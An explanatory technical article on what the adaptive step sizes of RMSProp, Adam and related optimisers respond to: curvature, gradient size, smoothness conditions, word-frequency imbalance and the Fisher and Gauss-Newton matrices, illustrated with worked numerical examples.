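# What adaptive step sizes in RMSProp and similar optimisers adapt to

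## What is an adaptive step size, and why is it unclear what it adapts to?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The aim is to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong those outputs are on the training data. An optimiser is the rule for making the adjustments. The simplest one, gradient descent, computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. It then moves each parameter downhill by an amount proportional to its slope. The constant of proportionality is the learning rate, η, which the user picks in advance.

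RMSProp, Adam and similar optimisers start from a learning rate, but they divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size before taking the step. The factor that multiplies the gradient therefore changes during training, and researchers call it an adaptive step size. Adam has become the default optimiser in machine learning, but it is much less clear what its step sizes adapt to. Many practitioners believe that they follow the curvature of the loss, even though the optimiser adjusts them using only gradients. For years nobody could say whether this was true or how it could be.

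### Curvature and the largest stable step

One fact about gradient descent underlies the whole question, and a loss with a single parameter x is enough to show it. Let the loss be a bowl:

L(x) = ½Sx²

The slope at x is Sx. The curvature, meaning the rate at which the slope changes as x moves, is S everywhere. A large S makes a narrow bowl with steep walls, a small S a wide and shallow one. Gradient descent subtracts η times the slope, so one step gives

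x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)·x

and every step multiplies x by the same factor. Take S = 100. With η = 0.005 the factor is 0.5 and x halves each time. With η = 0.01 it is zero, and x lands on the minimum in one step. At η = 0.015 the factor is −0.5: x jumps across the bottom to the other wall, but ends up half as far out. At η = 0.025 the factor is −1.5, each jump ends further out than the last, and after ten steps x is 58 times as far from the minimum as when it started. The boundary lies at a factor of −1. Gradient descent diverges when S exceeds 2/η or, read the other way round, the largest stable step is 2/S.

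With many parameters, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent behaves along each eigenvector of H as it does in the one-parameter bowl, with the eigenvalue replacing S. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, which S denotes from here on. The most sharply curved direction is the first to become unstable, so gradient descent diverges once S exceeds 2/η, even if the curvature is small in every other direction.

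This makes training with a single step size slow when curvature differs between parameters. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one parameter and 1 along another. The first parameter converges only if η is below 0.02. At η = 0.019, its distance from the minimum shrinks by a tenth per step, while the second's shrinks by only 1.9%, so cutting the distance a hundredfold takes 44 steps for the first and about 240 for the second. Separate step sizes of 0.01 and 1 would bring both to the minimum in one step. This is why people want to give each parameter its own step size, and why they hope those step sizes adapt to curvature.

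A quadratic approximates the loss of a real network only near a particular setting of the parameters. Its Hessian changes as the parameters change, so 2/S is a local limit that moves during training. Gradient descent on real networks often reaches this limit and oscillates there without diverging, a regime called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) points out that an optimiser could measure the sharpness at every step and set its step size to 2/S, with some extra computation, but neither RMSProp nor Adam does this.

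### From AdaGrad to Adam

The family begins with AdaGrad, which John Duchi and colleagues published in 2011. AdaGrad divides each parameter's gradient g by the root of the sum of all its squared gradients so far:

w ← w − η·g / √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₜ²)

In AdaGrad, a parameter that rarely receives a gradient has a small sum of squared gradients, so it takes large steps when it does receive one. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, tested this on film reviews, with one input for each of 10,000 frequent words, most of them absent from any given review. AdaGrad beat stochastic gradient descent with momentum by a wide margin. But because the sum never decreases, AdaGrad's step sizes can only shrink. On neural networks they shrink too fast, as Chih-Jen Lin explains in lecture slides, so RMSProp replaced the sum with an average that gives older gradients less and less weight.

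RMSProp first appeared in a lecture from an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, which later authors cite as Tieleman's *Lecture 6.5‐rmsprop* (2012). The lecture's subtitle describes the method: "Divide the Gradient by a Running Average of Its Recent Magnitude". This description does not mention curvature. The course slides, *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent* by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky (2012), list RMSProp and methods that use curvature information as two separate ways to speed up training on minibatches, the small random samples of data on which most networks train.

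For each parameter, with g its current gradient, RMSProp computes

ν ← β2·ν + (1 − β2)·g²

w ← w − (η/√ν)·g

The second-moment average ν is an exponential moving average of squared gradients. The constant β2, a little below 1, determines how far back the average reaches, which is roughly 100 steps at β2 = 0.99 and 1,000 at β2 = 0.999. The effective step size η/√ν, rather than the learning rate η, is what needs explaining. Many papers write the same update as w ← w − P⁻¹g, where the preconditioner P is the diagonal matrix diag(√ν)/η.

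Cohen and colleagues also study a stripped-down version, Scalar RMSProp, which keeps one ν for the entire network and feeds it the squared length of the whole gradient:

ν ← β2·ν + (1 − β2)·‖g‖²

w ← w − (η/√ν)·g

When β2 = 1, the average never changes and the algorithm is plain gradient descent. When β2 = 0, every step has length η, however large the gradient is. Nobody trains large models with Scalar RMSProp, but it is useful to study because it has only one effective step size, which can be compared with 2/S, the threshold from the theory of the bowl.

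Adam, the algorithm of Kingma and Ba, adds momentum: it steps along a running average m of recent gradients instead of the latest one. It also corrects both averages for having started at zero. At step t,

m ← β1·m + (1 − β1)·g

ν ← β2·ν + (1 − β2)·g²

w ← w − η·m̂/(√ν̂ + ε), where m̂ = m/(1 − β1ᵗ) and ν̂ = ν/(1 − β2ᵗ)

The defaults are η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correction matters because ν is a thousandth of g² after one step, so RMSProp with the same β2 and no correction would move the parameter by about 32η, while Adam moves it by η. Kingma and Ba saw runs without the correction diverge. If the momentum, the correction and ε are left out, the two algorithms are the same, which is why the theory usually begins with RMSProp.

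### The puzzle

Kingma and Ba gave several answers to the question of what Adam responds to, none of which is the Hessian. They observed that multiplying all the gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged, because the constant cancels between m̂ and √ν̂. They called m̂/√ν̂ a signal-to-noise ratio, and it shrinks the step where successive gradients disagree. They also wrote that Adam's preconditioner "adapts to the geometry of the data", reasoning that ν approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities that a model predicts.

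Cohen and colleagues call it "common folklore" that Adam and RMSProp adapt to curvature, which the Hessian describes, but they note that the update contains squared first derivatives and no second derivatives. They write that "it has remained unclear what precise property" of the loss landscape Scalar RMSProp's step size adapts to, and they cite a 2020 blog post by the optimisation theorist Francesco Orabona. They describe this in *Part II* of the paper's companion site as perhaps the most basic question about adaptive optimisers. Milligan also wrote, in the September 2025 master's thesis *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?*, that what these optimisers adapt to "is not clearly defined".

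The obvious answer, given in Damian's (2026) talk slides, *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows*, is that the optimiser adapts to the gradient scale. This correctly describes the update rule, but the same gradient can occur in places that call for very different steps. Suppose η = 0.1 and a parameter's gradient has stayed near 10 for long enough that ν = 100. The effective step size is then 0.1/10 = 0.01, wherever the parameter is. The examples below show what one step of that size does to three different losses.

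| Loss near the current point | Gradient | Curvature | Largest stable step | Effect of one step of size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight slope, L = 10x | 10 | 0 | no limit | loss falls by 1 |
| Wide bowl, S = 1, at x = 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | loss falls from 50 to 49 |
| Narrow bowl, S = 1,000, at x = 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.002 | loss rises from 0.05 to 4.05 |

On the slope, a step a hundred times longer would have been even better. In the wide bowl, the step is 1/200 of the stable limit, while in the narrow bowl it is five times the limit. The squared gradient is 100 in every row, so ν as it stands can't be used to distinguish the three cases.

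One step later, the gradients together do carry some information about curvature, although no single gradient does. In the narrow bowl, the parameter has overshot from 0.01 to −0.09, where the gradient is −90 and its square is 8,100. With β2 = 0.99, this raises ν from 100 to 180 and cuts the effective step size from 0.01 to about 0.0075. On the straight slope, the gradient is still 10, so the effective step size stays the same. A gradient-only method could in principle use this difference, but the example does not show that it ends up anywhere near the right step.

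### What a squared gradient contains

The overshoot is a reason to split the average squared gradient into its parts. Suppose a parameter in a bowl with S = 10 hops back and forth between x = 0.4 and x = −0.2. Its gradients alternate between 4 and −2, so their squares alternate between 16 and 4 and average 10. At the average position, x = 0.1, the gradient is 1 and its square is 1. The other 9 comes from the hopping and equals S² times the squared distance from the average position, 100 × 0.3². If the gradients come from minibatches, so that each one is off by +2 or −2 at random, the average square rises by 4, the variance of the error, to 14.

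The same accounting holds approximately for each parameter of a network:

average squared gradient ≈ squared gradient at the averaged position + oscillation part + minibatch variance

Cohen and colleagues give the first two terms for full-batch training, in which every gradient uses all the training data and the third term is zero. The second term, which comes from oscillation, is the diagonal of HΣH, where H is the Hessian and Σ is the covariance of the weights' oscillation around their averaged path. The Hessian does not appear in the first term, and the third depends on how much the gradients differ between training examples.

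Much of the disagreement over what the step sizes adapt to is about which of these terms dominates. If the first does, the effective step size reflects how steep the loss is along the averaged path, and is linked to curvature only if some separate property of neural networks ties steepness to curvature. If the oscillation term dominates, curvature enters through the instability seen in the bowl, and the stable limit 2/S is the natural candidate for what the step size adapts to. The Fisher interpretation and the view that ν mostly measures noise both depend on minibatch variance. The Fisher interpretation does so because the Fisher matrix averages over single examples, whose gradients can cancel in the mean and still have large squares.

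Some evidence on the relative sizes comes from a setting without noise. In *Part III* of the companion site, Cohen and colleagues train a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, with full-batch RMSProp on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Most of the squared gradient in this experiment comes from oscillation. They picture the optimiser moving along a valley while bouncing between its walls, with the walls contributing most of ν and the valley floor rather little. Minibatch training could be quite different, because the variance is then no longer zero and the noise also perturbs the weights.

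### What would count as an answer

What the step size adapts to is a narrower question than why Adam works so well, and the two are easily confused. Milligan's thesis, despite its title, is largely about the second. It identifies properties of training problems that make gradient descent fail while Adam still works, such as the very uneven frequencies of words in language data. Orabona, in *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale-Freeness, and Relaxed Smoothness*, warns that the broader question may be ill-posed, since Adam could look like the best algorithm because researchers have kept only the network designs on which it performs well. Neither point settles what determines η/√ν at a given moment in training. Even if η/√ν closely tracks some property of the loss, it could still be a poor step size.

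To answer the narrower question, we need a quantity that the loss defines at the current weights and that predicts the effective step size. The squared gradient at the averaged position and the sharpness both meet the first condition, because we can compute them from the weights and the training data without knowing how the optimiser got there. The recent gradients don't meet it, because they also depend on the optimiser's path, and two runs could reach the same weights with different values of ν. We can then test each candidate by comparing its predicted step size with the one in use.

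Changing the learning rate η can distinguish these two possibilities. Suppose the user doubles η and the optimiser passes through the same weights. If ν equals the squared gradient at the averaged position, ν stays the same and the effective step size doubles. If the effective step size equals 2/S, it cannot change, so ν has to quadruple to offset the larger η.

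## Do the step sizes track gradient size, and does gradient size reveal curvature?

By definition, RMSProp's effective step size for each parameter is the learning rate divided by the parameter's recent gradient size. Several consequences of this rule hold for any loss function, and they show how much of the optimiser's behaviour can be explained without curvature.

### What follows from the rule alone

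Multiplying the loss by 100 divides the effective step size by 100 and leaves the steps themselves unchanged, as Kingma and Ba observed. This doesn't show whether the step size tracks inverse gradient size or inverse curvature, because the gradient and the Hessian both grow by a factor of 100. The largest stable step size, 2/S, also falls to a hundredth, which can make the change look like adaptation to curvature.

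A change of units separates gradient size from curvature. Suppose a network stores y = x/10 instead of the parameter x. The slope with respect to y is ten times the slope with respect to x, and the curvature is 100 times as large. On the gradient-size reading, the effective step size falls tenfold while the largest stable step falls a hundredfold, so the user has to cut η tenfold to make up the difference. The learning rate in RMSProp is therefore a length, roughly the distance a parameter moves per step. If ν reflected only the steepness of the loss, η/√ν would match the stable limit only when the user happened to choose the right η.

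Without memory (β2 = 0), Scalar RMSProp becomes normalised gradient descent, which takes steps of fixed length η, and RMSProp becomes sign descent, which moves every parameter up or down by η. In sign descent, a parameter with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 1,000. With a longer memory, a parameter moves further than η only when its current gradient is larger than its recent average.

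The rule also explains why the effective step size usually grows early in training, before any oscillation begins. Gradients tend to shrink during this phase, so ν falls and the effective step size rises. Cohen and colleagues point out that Scalar RMSProp then follows the same path as gradient descent with very small steps, but at a different and generally increasing speed. It behaves like gradient descent with warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate over the first part of training. Curvature has no role in this growth, and it tends to rise over the same period, which reduces the largest stable step size even as the effective step size increases.

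A parameter may have a small gradient because it is close to its best value, because it lies on a plateau, or because it belongs to a word that rarely occurs in the data. Dividing by gradient size is a sensible response to curvature only if large gradients coincide with high curvature.

### A curvature bound that grows with the gradient

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*. Optimisation theory usually assumes that one constant bounds the curvature everywhere. They replaced the constant with a bound that depends on the gradient, and called a loss (L0, L1)-smooth if, at every setting of the weights,

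‖H‖ ≤ L0 + L1·‖∇L‖

Here ‖H‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in absolute value, ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient, and L0 and L1 are constants. The usual assumption is the special case L1 = 0.

Since the sharpness is at most L0 + L1·‖∇L‖, the largest stable step is at least 2/(L0 + L1·‖∇L‖). Where the gradient is large, this lower bound is close to (2/L1)/‖∇L‖, and using it as the step size gives approximately normalised gradient descent with a learning rate of 2/L1. Where the gradient is small, the bound approaches 2/L0.

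For example, the loss L(x) = eˣ + e⁻ˣ satisfies the condition with L0 = 2 and L1 = 1, because its curvature is never more than 2 plus the size of its gradient. The gradient and curvature are both about 148 at x = 5, while at the minimum, x = 0, the gradient is zero and the curvature is 2. Starting from x = 5, gradient descent with a conservative step size of 1/(2 + ‖∇L‖) gets within 0.003 of the minimum in eight steps, as the step size grows from 0.0066 towards 0.5. With the step size fixed at 0.0066, it needs nearly 500 steps.

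Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this advantage for gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. Up to a factor of two in the step size, clipping is equivalent to dividing by the gradient norm plus a constant. Let Δ be the amount by which the initial loss exceeds the minimum, and M the largest gradient norm at any point whose loss is no higher than the initial one. To find a point with gradient norm ε, clipped gradient descent needs at most on the order of

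L0·Δ/ε² + L1²·Δ/L0

steps when L1 is at least 1. With a fixed step size, the number can be as large as L1·M·Δ/(ε²·log M), up to constants. The first expression does not contain M, so a bad starting point with very steep slopes can make the fixed step size arbitrarily slower.

However, the condition bounds curvature only from above. A straight slope satisfies it however steep it is, and so does any quadratic, with L1 = 0, even though its curvature doesn't depend on the gradient. A step size based on the bound is safe but may be far smaller than the largest stable step. Gradient size reveals curvature only if the two rise and fall together during training, which has to be tested by experiment.

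### Do gradient and curvature rise together in training?

Zhang and colleagues estimated gradient size and curvature along training runs. With default settings, they found a strong positive correlation for an LSTM, a recurrent network, trained on the Penn Treebank text collection, but none for a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The LSTM's defaults were a learning rate of 30, with clipping. Changing the optimiser settings changed the results. The correlation appeared when they trained the same ResNet with clipping and a large learning rate, and it became much weaker when they trained the LSTM without clipping at a lower learning rate. They argue that clipping allows the optimiser to cross sharply curved regions without diverging, whereas an unclipped optimiser needs a small learning rate and stays where curvature hardly varies.

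They also suggested a reason for the correlation. In a network with several layers, the formulas for the gradient and the Hessian share factors, including products of the weight matrices and the prediction error. Large weights or large errors can therefore make both larger.

More recently, Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025) tested the condition one layer at a time in *Gluon*. They trained NanoGPT, a language model with 124 million parameters, using Scion, an optimiser that sets the length of each layer's step directly. They found that L0 + L1 times the layer's gradient norm closely matched the estimated curvature, with L0 ≈ 0 in every layer. If L0 is zero and the bound is tight, curvature is proportional to gradient size. Dividing by gradient size would then adjust for curvature exactly, up to a constant factor, which would strongly support the gradient-size reading.

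Minibatch noise may account for part of the fit, because of how the curvature is estimated. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025), following Zhang and colleagues and Riabinin and colleagues, divides the change in the gradient from one step to the next by the distance moved, with the two gradients coming from different minibatches. When minibatch noise is much larger than the true gradient, two such gradients differ by about as much as their own size, even on a straight slope. If the step length is also fixed in advance, the estimated curvature comes out proportional to the gradient norm, with L0 ≈ 0, whatever the real curvature is.

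Minibatch noise can't account for all of the fit. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), a thesis, includes the same comparison for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients, which have no such noise, and again finds that the condition fits. The thesis also reports a fit for NanoGPT trained with AdamW, the variant of Adam used to train most language models.

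Alimisis and colleagues raise a different objection, about the direction of change. In some training runs the gradient norm rises over the first iterations. A step size based on (L0, L1)-smoothness should then fall, but practitioners raise the learning rate at exactly this point. They propose to bound curvature by the loss instead:

‖H‖ ≤ H0 + H1·(L − L*)

where L* is the lowest possible loss and H0 and H1 are constants. Every (L0, L1)-smooth loss also satisfies this condition. In language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, trained slowly with clipped stochastic gradient descent, the estimated curvature fell roughly in a straight line as the loss fell.

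This relationship doesn't last either. When the 70-million-parameter model was trained at higher learning rates, curvature first fell, then began to rise while the loss was still falling. The rise began at the same loss value for every learning rate and initialisation tested. Only about 20% of the total reduction in loss happened while curvature was falling.

They also prove that (L0, L1)-smoothness fails for simple two-layer networks, even when the two layers have weights of equal size or the loss includes a penalty on large weights. A network with just two weights, u and v, shows how badly things can go without such restrictions. Let the loss be

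L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)²

At every point where uv = 1, the loss and the gradient are both zero, while the sharpness is u² + v². The sharpness is 2 at u = v = 1 and about 100 at u = 10, v = 0.1, and it grows without limit further out. So no formula based on the loss or the gradient can recover the curvature at these points.

### Convergence rates for RMSProp and Adam

Even so, there are losses on which gradient and curvature do shrink together, and on these RMSProp and Adam have a provable advantage. Vaswani, Sun and Babanezhad (2026), in *Convergence of Steepest Descent and Adam under Non-Uniform Smoothness*, analyse the full-batch versions of both, with a separate step size for each parameter. They assume that the loss is never negative and, after shifting it so that its lowest value is zero, that it satisfies two conditions:

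‖H‖ ≤ H0 + H1·L

‖∇L‖ ≥ μ·L^τ, with 0 < τ ≤ 1

The first condition is the loss-based bound on curvature. The second, a Łojasiewicz condition, guarantees that the gradient is not too small while the loss is still high, which rules out plateaus and poor local minima. For RMSProp and Adam, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. When τ = 1, the two conditions together imply ‖H‖ ≤ H0 + (H1/μ)·‖∇L‖, which is Zhang and colleagues' condition again.

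Sign descent is the easiest case to follow. If η is small enough, one step satisfies

L_new ≤ L − η·‖∇L‖ + η²·(H0 + H1·L)

The middle term is the progress from moving downhill, and the last term bounds the damage from curvature. With τ = 1 and L above H0/H1, the progress is at least ημL and the damage is at most 2η²H1·L. Both bounds are proportional to the loss, so with a constant, suitably small η, each step reduces the loss by at least a fixed percentage. Below H0/H1, the damage can stay near η²·H0 while the progress keeps shrinking, so reducing the loss further requires a smaller learning rate. RMSProp's average also contains older gradients, which could be much larger than the current one. Vaswani and colleagues handle this by bounding how much the gradient can change between nearby points. For Adam, they also require β1 ≤ β2.

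The table gives the number of steps that suffice to bring the loss down to ε, leaving out constants.

| Method | ε above H0/H1 | ε below H0/H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and normalised descent | log(1/ε) | 1/ε^τ |
| RMSProp and Adam, τ ≤ ½ | log(1/ε) | 1/ε^(2τ) |
| RMSProp and Adam, τ > ½ | log(1/ε) | 1/ε^(4τ−1) |

If H0 = 0, the fast rate holds however small the loss gets, as with the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−θ)) in a single parameter θ. At θ = 5, its gradient has size 0.0067 and its curvature is 0.0066, and as θ grows both shrink towards zero in almost equal proportion. Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, while sign descent keeps adding η to θ, which multiplies the loss by about e^(−η) each time. Vaswani and colleagues prove that after T steps, the loss under gradient descent, with or without momentum, is still at least of order 1/T, while under RMSProp and Adam it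 falls exponentially. The 1/T limit also applies to AdaGrad and to AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that never lets the denominator fall, because neither can increase its effective step size when the gradients shrink.

Gradient descent is instead faster on a quadratic loss with positive curvature in every direction, where H1 can be zero and τ = ½. Normalised descent needs on the order of 1/√ε steps, so reducing the loss by another factor of 100 takes ten times as many steps, whereas gradient descent needs only a fixed number of extra steps. Dividing by gradient size therefore works well on some losses and poorly on others, and the theorems do not establish which kind a large network resembles. Vaswani and colleagues prove their conditions for logistic regression and for certain two-layer networks, and cite the measurements of Alimisis and colleagues for language models.

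### Common words and rare words

A bound that relates the length of the whole gradient to the sharpness can justify at most a single step size for the whole network, as in Scalar RMSProp. To justify a separate step size for each parameter, we need parameters with larger gradients to also have more curvature. In *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed a version of the (L0, L1) condition for each parameter, which they considered a better description of Transformers, the networks behind modern language models.

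*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for such a pattern. A language model is trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, with each possible word as a class. Word frequencies are uneven, with the kth most common word having a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, but rare words together make up a large share of the text. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT2-Small on Wikipedia text and divided the words by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Adam reduced the loss in every group. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare words, and for the rarest group the loss was still above its starting value after 15,000 steps.

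To check that uneven frequencies were responsible, they created the same imbalance in images. They took MNIST, which has about 5,000 images of each handwritten digit, and added roughly 10,000 new classes with five images each, identified by a small barcode in the corner of the image. On the combined data, gradient descent made almost no progress on the half from the rare classes, while Adam learned both halves. On the barcoded images alone, which are balanced across classes, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps. These runs were full-batch, so minibatch noise can't explain the difference.

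They also compared normalised gradient descent with sign descent. Normalising the whole gradient helped, but sign descent helped more with the rare classes and performed about as well as Adam. The relative size of different parameters' steps therefore mattered most.

The simplest model with this behaviour is a linear softmax classifier. It has one row of weights w_k for each of its c classes. For an input x, it computes a score w_k·x for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p_k that add up to one. The loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. For a single example, differentiating once and then twice with respect to the row w_k gives

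gradient: (p_k − 1)·x if y = k, and p_k·x otherwise

Hessian block: p_k(1 − p_k)·x·xᵀ

Now average over the data. Let π_k be the frequency of class k, and suppose the model has learned enough to give the correct class a probability p that is well above chance, while the probability of any particular wrong class is around 1/c. The examples of class k make up a fraction π_k of the data, and all other examples contribute only terms of order 1/c. Therefore

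average gradient ≈ −(1 − p)·π_k·(mean input of class k)

average Hessian block ≈ p(1 − p)·π_k·(mean of x·xᵀ in class k)

The gradient and the Hessian block are both proportional to the class frequency π_k. Kunstner and colleagues divide the length of the gradient by the trace of the Hessian block (the sum of its diagonal entries), so π_k cancels and the ratio depends only on p and the inputs. If these are similar for all classes, a row whose gradient is a tenth as long as another's also has a tenth of the curvature.

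At the start of training, gradient size does not reveal curvature. When all weights are zero, each of the c classes has probability 1/c, so every row has the same Hessian block, but the gradients already depend on class frequency. The table gives the values for 10,000 classes, with all inputs close to one vector of length 1.

| | Gradient, word with frequency 1% | Gradient, word with frequency 0.1% | Hessian trace, 1% | Hessian trace, 0.1% |
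|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 0.0099 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Correct words get p = 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 |

In the first row, dividing by gradient size gives the rarer word a step size 11 times as large, even though the two words have the same curvature. In the second row, it gives the rarer word a step size 10 times as large, which matches its lower curvature.

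Kunstner and colleagues observed this development in a softmax model with 4,095 classes, trained with Adam on random inputs. They plotted each row's gradient norm against its Hessian trace at several points in training, but gave no correlation coefficients. The plots show no correlation at initialisation. During training, the rows fall along a line in order of class frequency, with the rarest classes slightly off it because Adam fits them sooner and their p approaches 1. Under gradient descent, the pattern appears only for the frequent classes, which are the ones the model learns. They found similar patterns in the last layers of a convolutional network, a ResNet and a small Transformer.

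As a control, they then reversed the sign of all the weights at each point on Adam's path and measured again. The data and the loss function were the same, but the correlation was now negative. Their caption reads, "The correlation only holds while training." The formulas suggest this happens because the reversed model gives very little probability to the correct word, so a common word keeps its large gradient but loses the curvature that its own examples used to supply.

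### How much the correlations can prove

The class-imbalance result is stronger evidence than a scatter plot alone because it includes a mechanism. A class's gradient and Hessian block both scale with its frequency, so dividing by gradient size roughly corrects for differences in curvature between common and rare words. Kunstner and colleagues say this justifies, in a simple setting, the intuition that Adam-like methods can "adapt to curvature".

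But this only concerns relative step sizes. If the gradients of two rows differ tenfold and their curvatures do too, dividing by gradient size gives their step sizes the right ratio at any learning rate, but doesn't determine how large they are. Doubling η doubles both step sizes, and the correlation doesn't bring them back to the stable limit. The derivation also applies to whole rows of the output layer, so it doesn't explain differences between parameters in the same row. For the middle layers, Kunstner and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen if certain weights respond to features that are common or rare in the data.

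Step sizes that match the curvature of each parameter can still produce a poor step. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) finds that Adam helps less when the Hessian is dense, meaning that the slope along one parameter depends strongly on many others. The softmax model is a favourable case for Adam because the blocks of its Hessian that link different classes are orders of magnitude smaller than the blocks on the diagonal.

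Gradient size alone doesn't reveal curvature. In the bowl L = ½Sx², the gradient has size S·|x|, which is curvature times distance from the minimum, and only the distance changes as x moves. Suppose S = 100, η = 0.01, and √ν equals the current gradient size. At x = 1, the effective step size is 0.0001, a 200th of the stable limit of 0.02. At x = 0.005 it equals the limit, and at x = 0.00005 it is 100 times too large, although the curvature is still 100. Gradient sizes show which of two parameters has the higher curvature only if both are about equally far from their minima, since a narrow bowl and a wide one can have the same gradient at different distances.

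This example is quadratic and a network's loss is not, but *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) finds that quadratic approximations predict the training of language models surprisingly well over short timescales. While such an approximation holds, the Hessian is effectively constant, so any change in gradient size must come from something other than a change in curvature. The softmax result also depends on the choice of loss. If the same linear model minimises squared error instead, the Hessian block is the average of x·xᵀ over all the data, up to a constant. This average does not depend on class frequency or prediction error, so it is the same for common and rare words and does not shrink as the model improves.

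Defenders of the gradient-size reading can reply that gradient size and curvature might still be correlated along the path training takes, even if they aren't everywhere in weight space. Kunstner and colleagues claim only this, and counterexamples such as the bowl and the reversed set of weights don't refute it. But whether the correlation holds then depends on the optimiser as well as the loss, since the ResNet showed it only with clipping and a large learning rate. The claim also needs a separate reason for each setting in which it is supposed to hold, such as class frequency for the output layer of a language model.

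Oscillation is another reason gradient size can depend on curvature. As x approaches the bowl's minimum, the shrinking gradient raises the effective step size until it exceeds 2/S. Cohen and colleagues note that RMSProp reaches the edge of stability even on quadratics, where gradient descent does not. From then on, part of the gradient comes from oscillation, and the size of that part depends on S.

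## Is the average squared gradient an estimate of the Fisher or Gauss-Newton matrix?

Curvature could also enter ν without oscillation. An older explanation starts from a theorem in statistics. If labels follow the probabilities a model assigns to them, the average squared slope of the log-probability equals minus its average curvature. An optimiser that averages squared gradients could then measure curvature without computing a second derivative. This is the idea behind Kingma and Ba's remark that ν approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

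### Three matrices and the Hessian

The theorem is relevant to neural networks because the usual losses are negative log-probabilities, as Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain in the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Squared error is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a bell curve centred on the network's output.

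Let g_n be the gradient of the loss on training example n alone, and ĝ_n(y) the gradient that example would give if its label were y. Three matrices then have similar names or similar formulas:

Fisher: F = average over n of E[ĝ_n(y)·ĝ_n(y)ᵀ], with y drawn from the model's own probabilities

empirical Fisher: F̃ = average over n of g_n·g_nᵀ, with the observed labels

Gauss-Newton: G = average over n of J_nᵀ·A_n·J_n

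Here J_n holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and A_n is the second derivative of the loss with respect to those outputs. G is one part of the Hessian. For a single weight and a single output f, differentiating the loss ℓ(f) twice gives

ℓ″(f)·(f′)² + ℓ′(f)·f″

and G keeps only the first term. It equals the Hessian if the output is linear in the weights, since f″ is then zero, or if the network fits every example perfectly, so that ℓ′ is zero. It approximates the Hessian when the errors are small.

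For squared error and softmax cross-entropy, the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are the same, so the Fisher approximates the Hessian under the same conditions as the Gauss-Newton matrix does. The empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher only if the observed labels follow the model's probabilities and there are enough of them.

### A logistic model with one parameter

Suppose every example has the same input, and the model predicts label 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is its only weight. The gradient on one example is p − 1 if the label is 1 and p if it is 0. The second derivative is p(1 − p) for either label. The Fisher weights the two squared gradients by the model's own probabilities:

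F = p·(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·p² = p(1 − p)

This is exactly the Hessian. The empirical Fisher weights the same two squares by the observed label frequencies, so if 90% of the labels are 1, it is 0.9·(1 − p)² + 0.1·p².

| Model's probability of label 1 | Hessian and Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (the minimum) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.098 |

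Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the curvature nearly triples while the empirical Fisher falls by two thirds. They are equal at the minimum because this model can reproduce the label frequencies exactly. If instead every label is 1 and the model has reached p = 0.99, the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, about a hundredth of the curvature.

### The argument that Adam follows the natural gradient

Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, measures the size of a step d by how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities instead of how far it moves the weights. For small steps, this change, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is about ½·dᵀFd. The steepest descent direction under this measure is −F⁻¹g, which resembles a Newton step because F approximates the Hessian.

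*FAdam* (Hwang, 2024) gives the most detailed derivation of Adam from this update. A network with a billion weights would need a Fisher matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, so Hwang keeps only the diagonal. Drawing labels from the model takes extra computation, so the derivation uses the observed labels. It estimates the diagonal on a minibatch and smooths the estimate with a moving average. It then replaces the average of the squared per-example gradients with the square of the average gradient, which the optimiser has already computed. The resulting update divides the minibatch gradient g by a moving average of g². RMSProp differs only in dividing by the square root of that average.

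Each of these replacements can break the link to curvature, and they do so under different conditions.

### Observed labels

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) warned that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than the Fisher as a curvature matrix. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) developed this warning into a systematic objection in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* and answered the two usual defences of the empirical Fisher.

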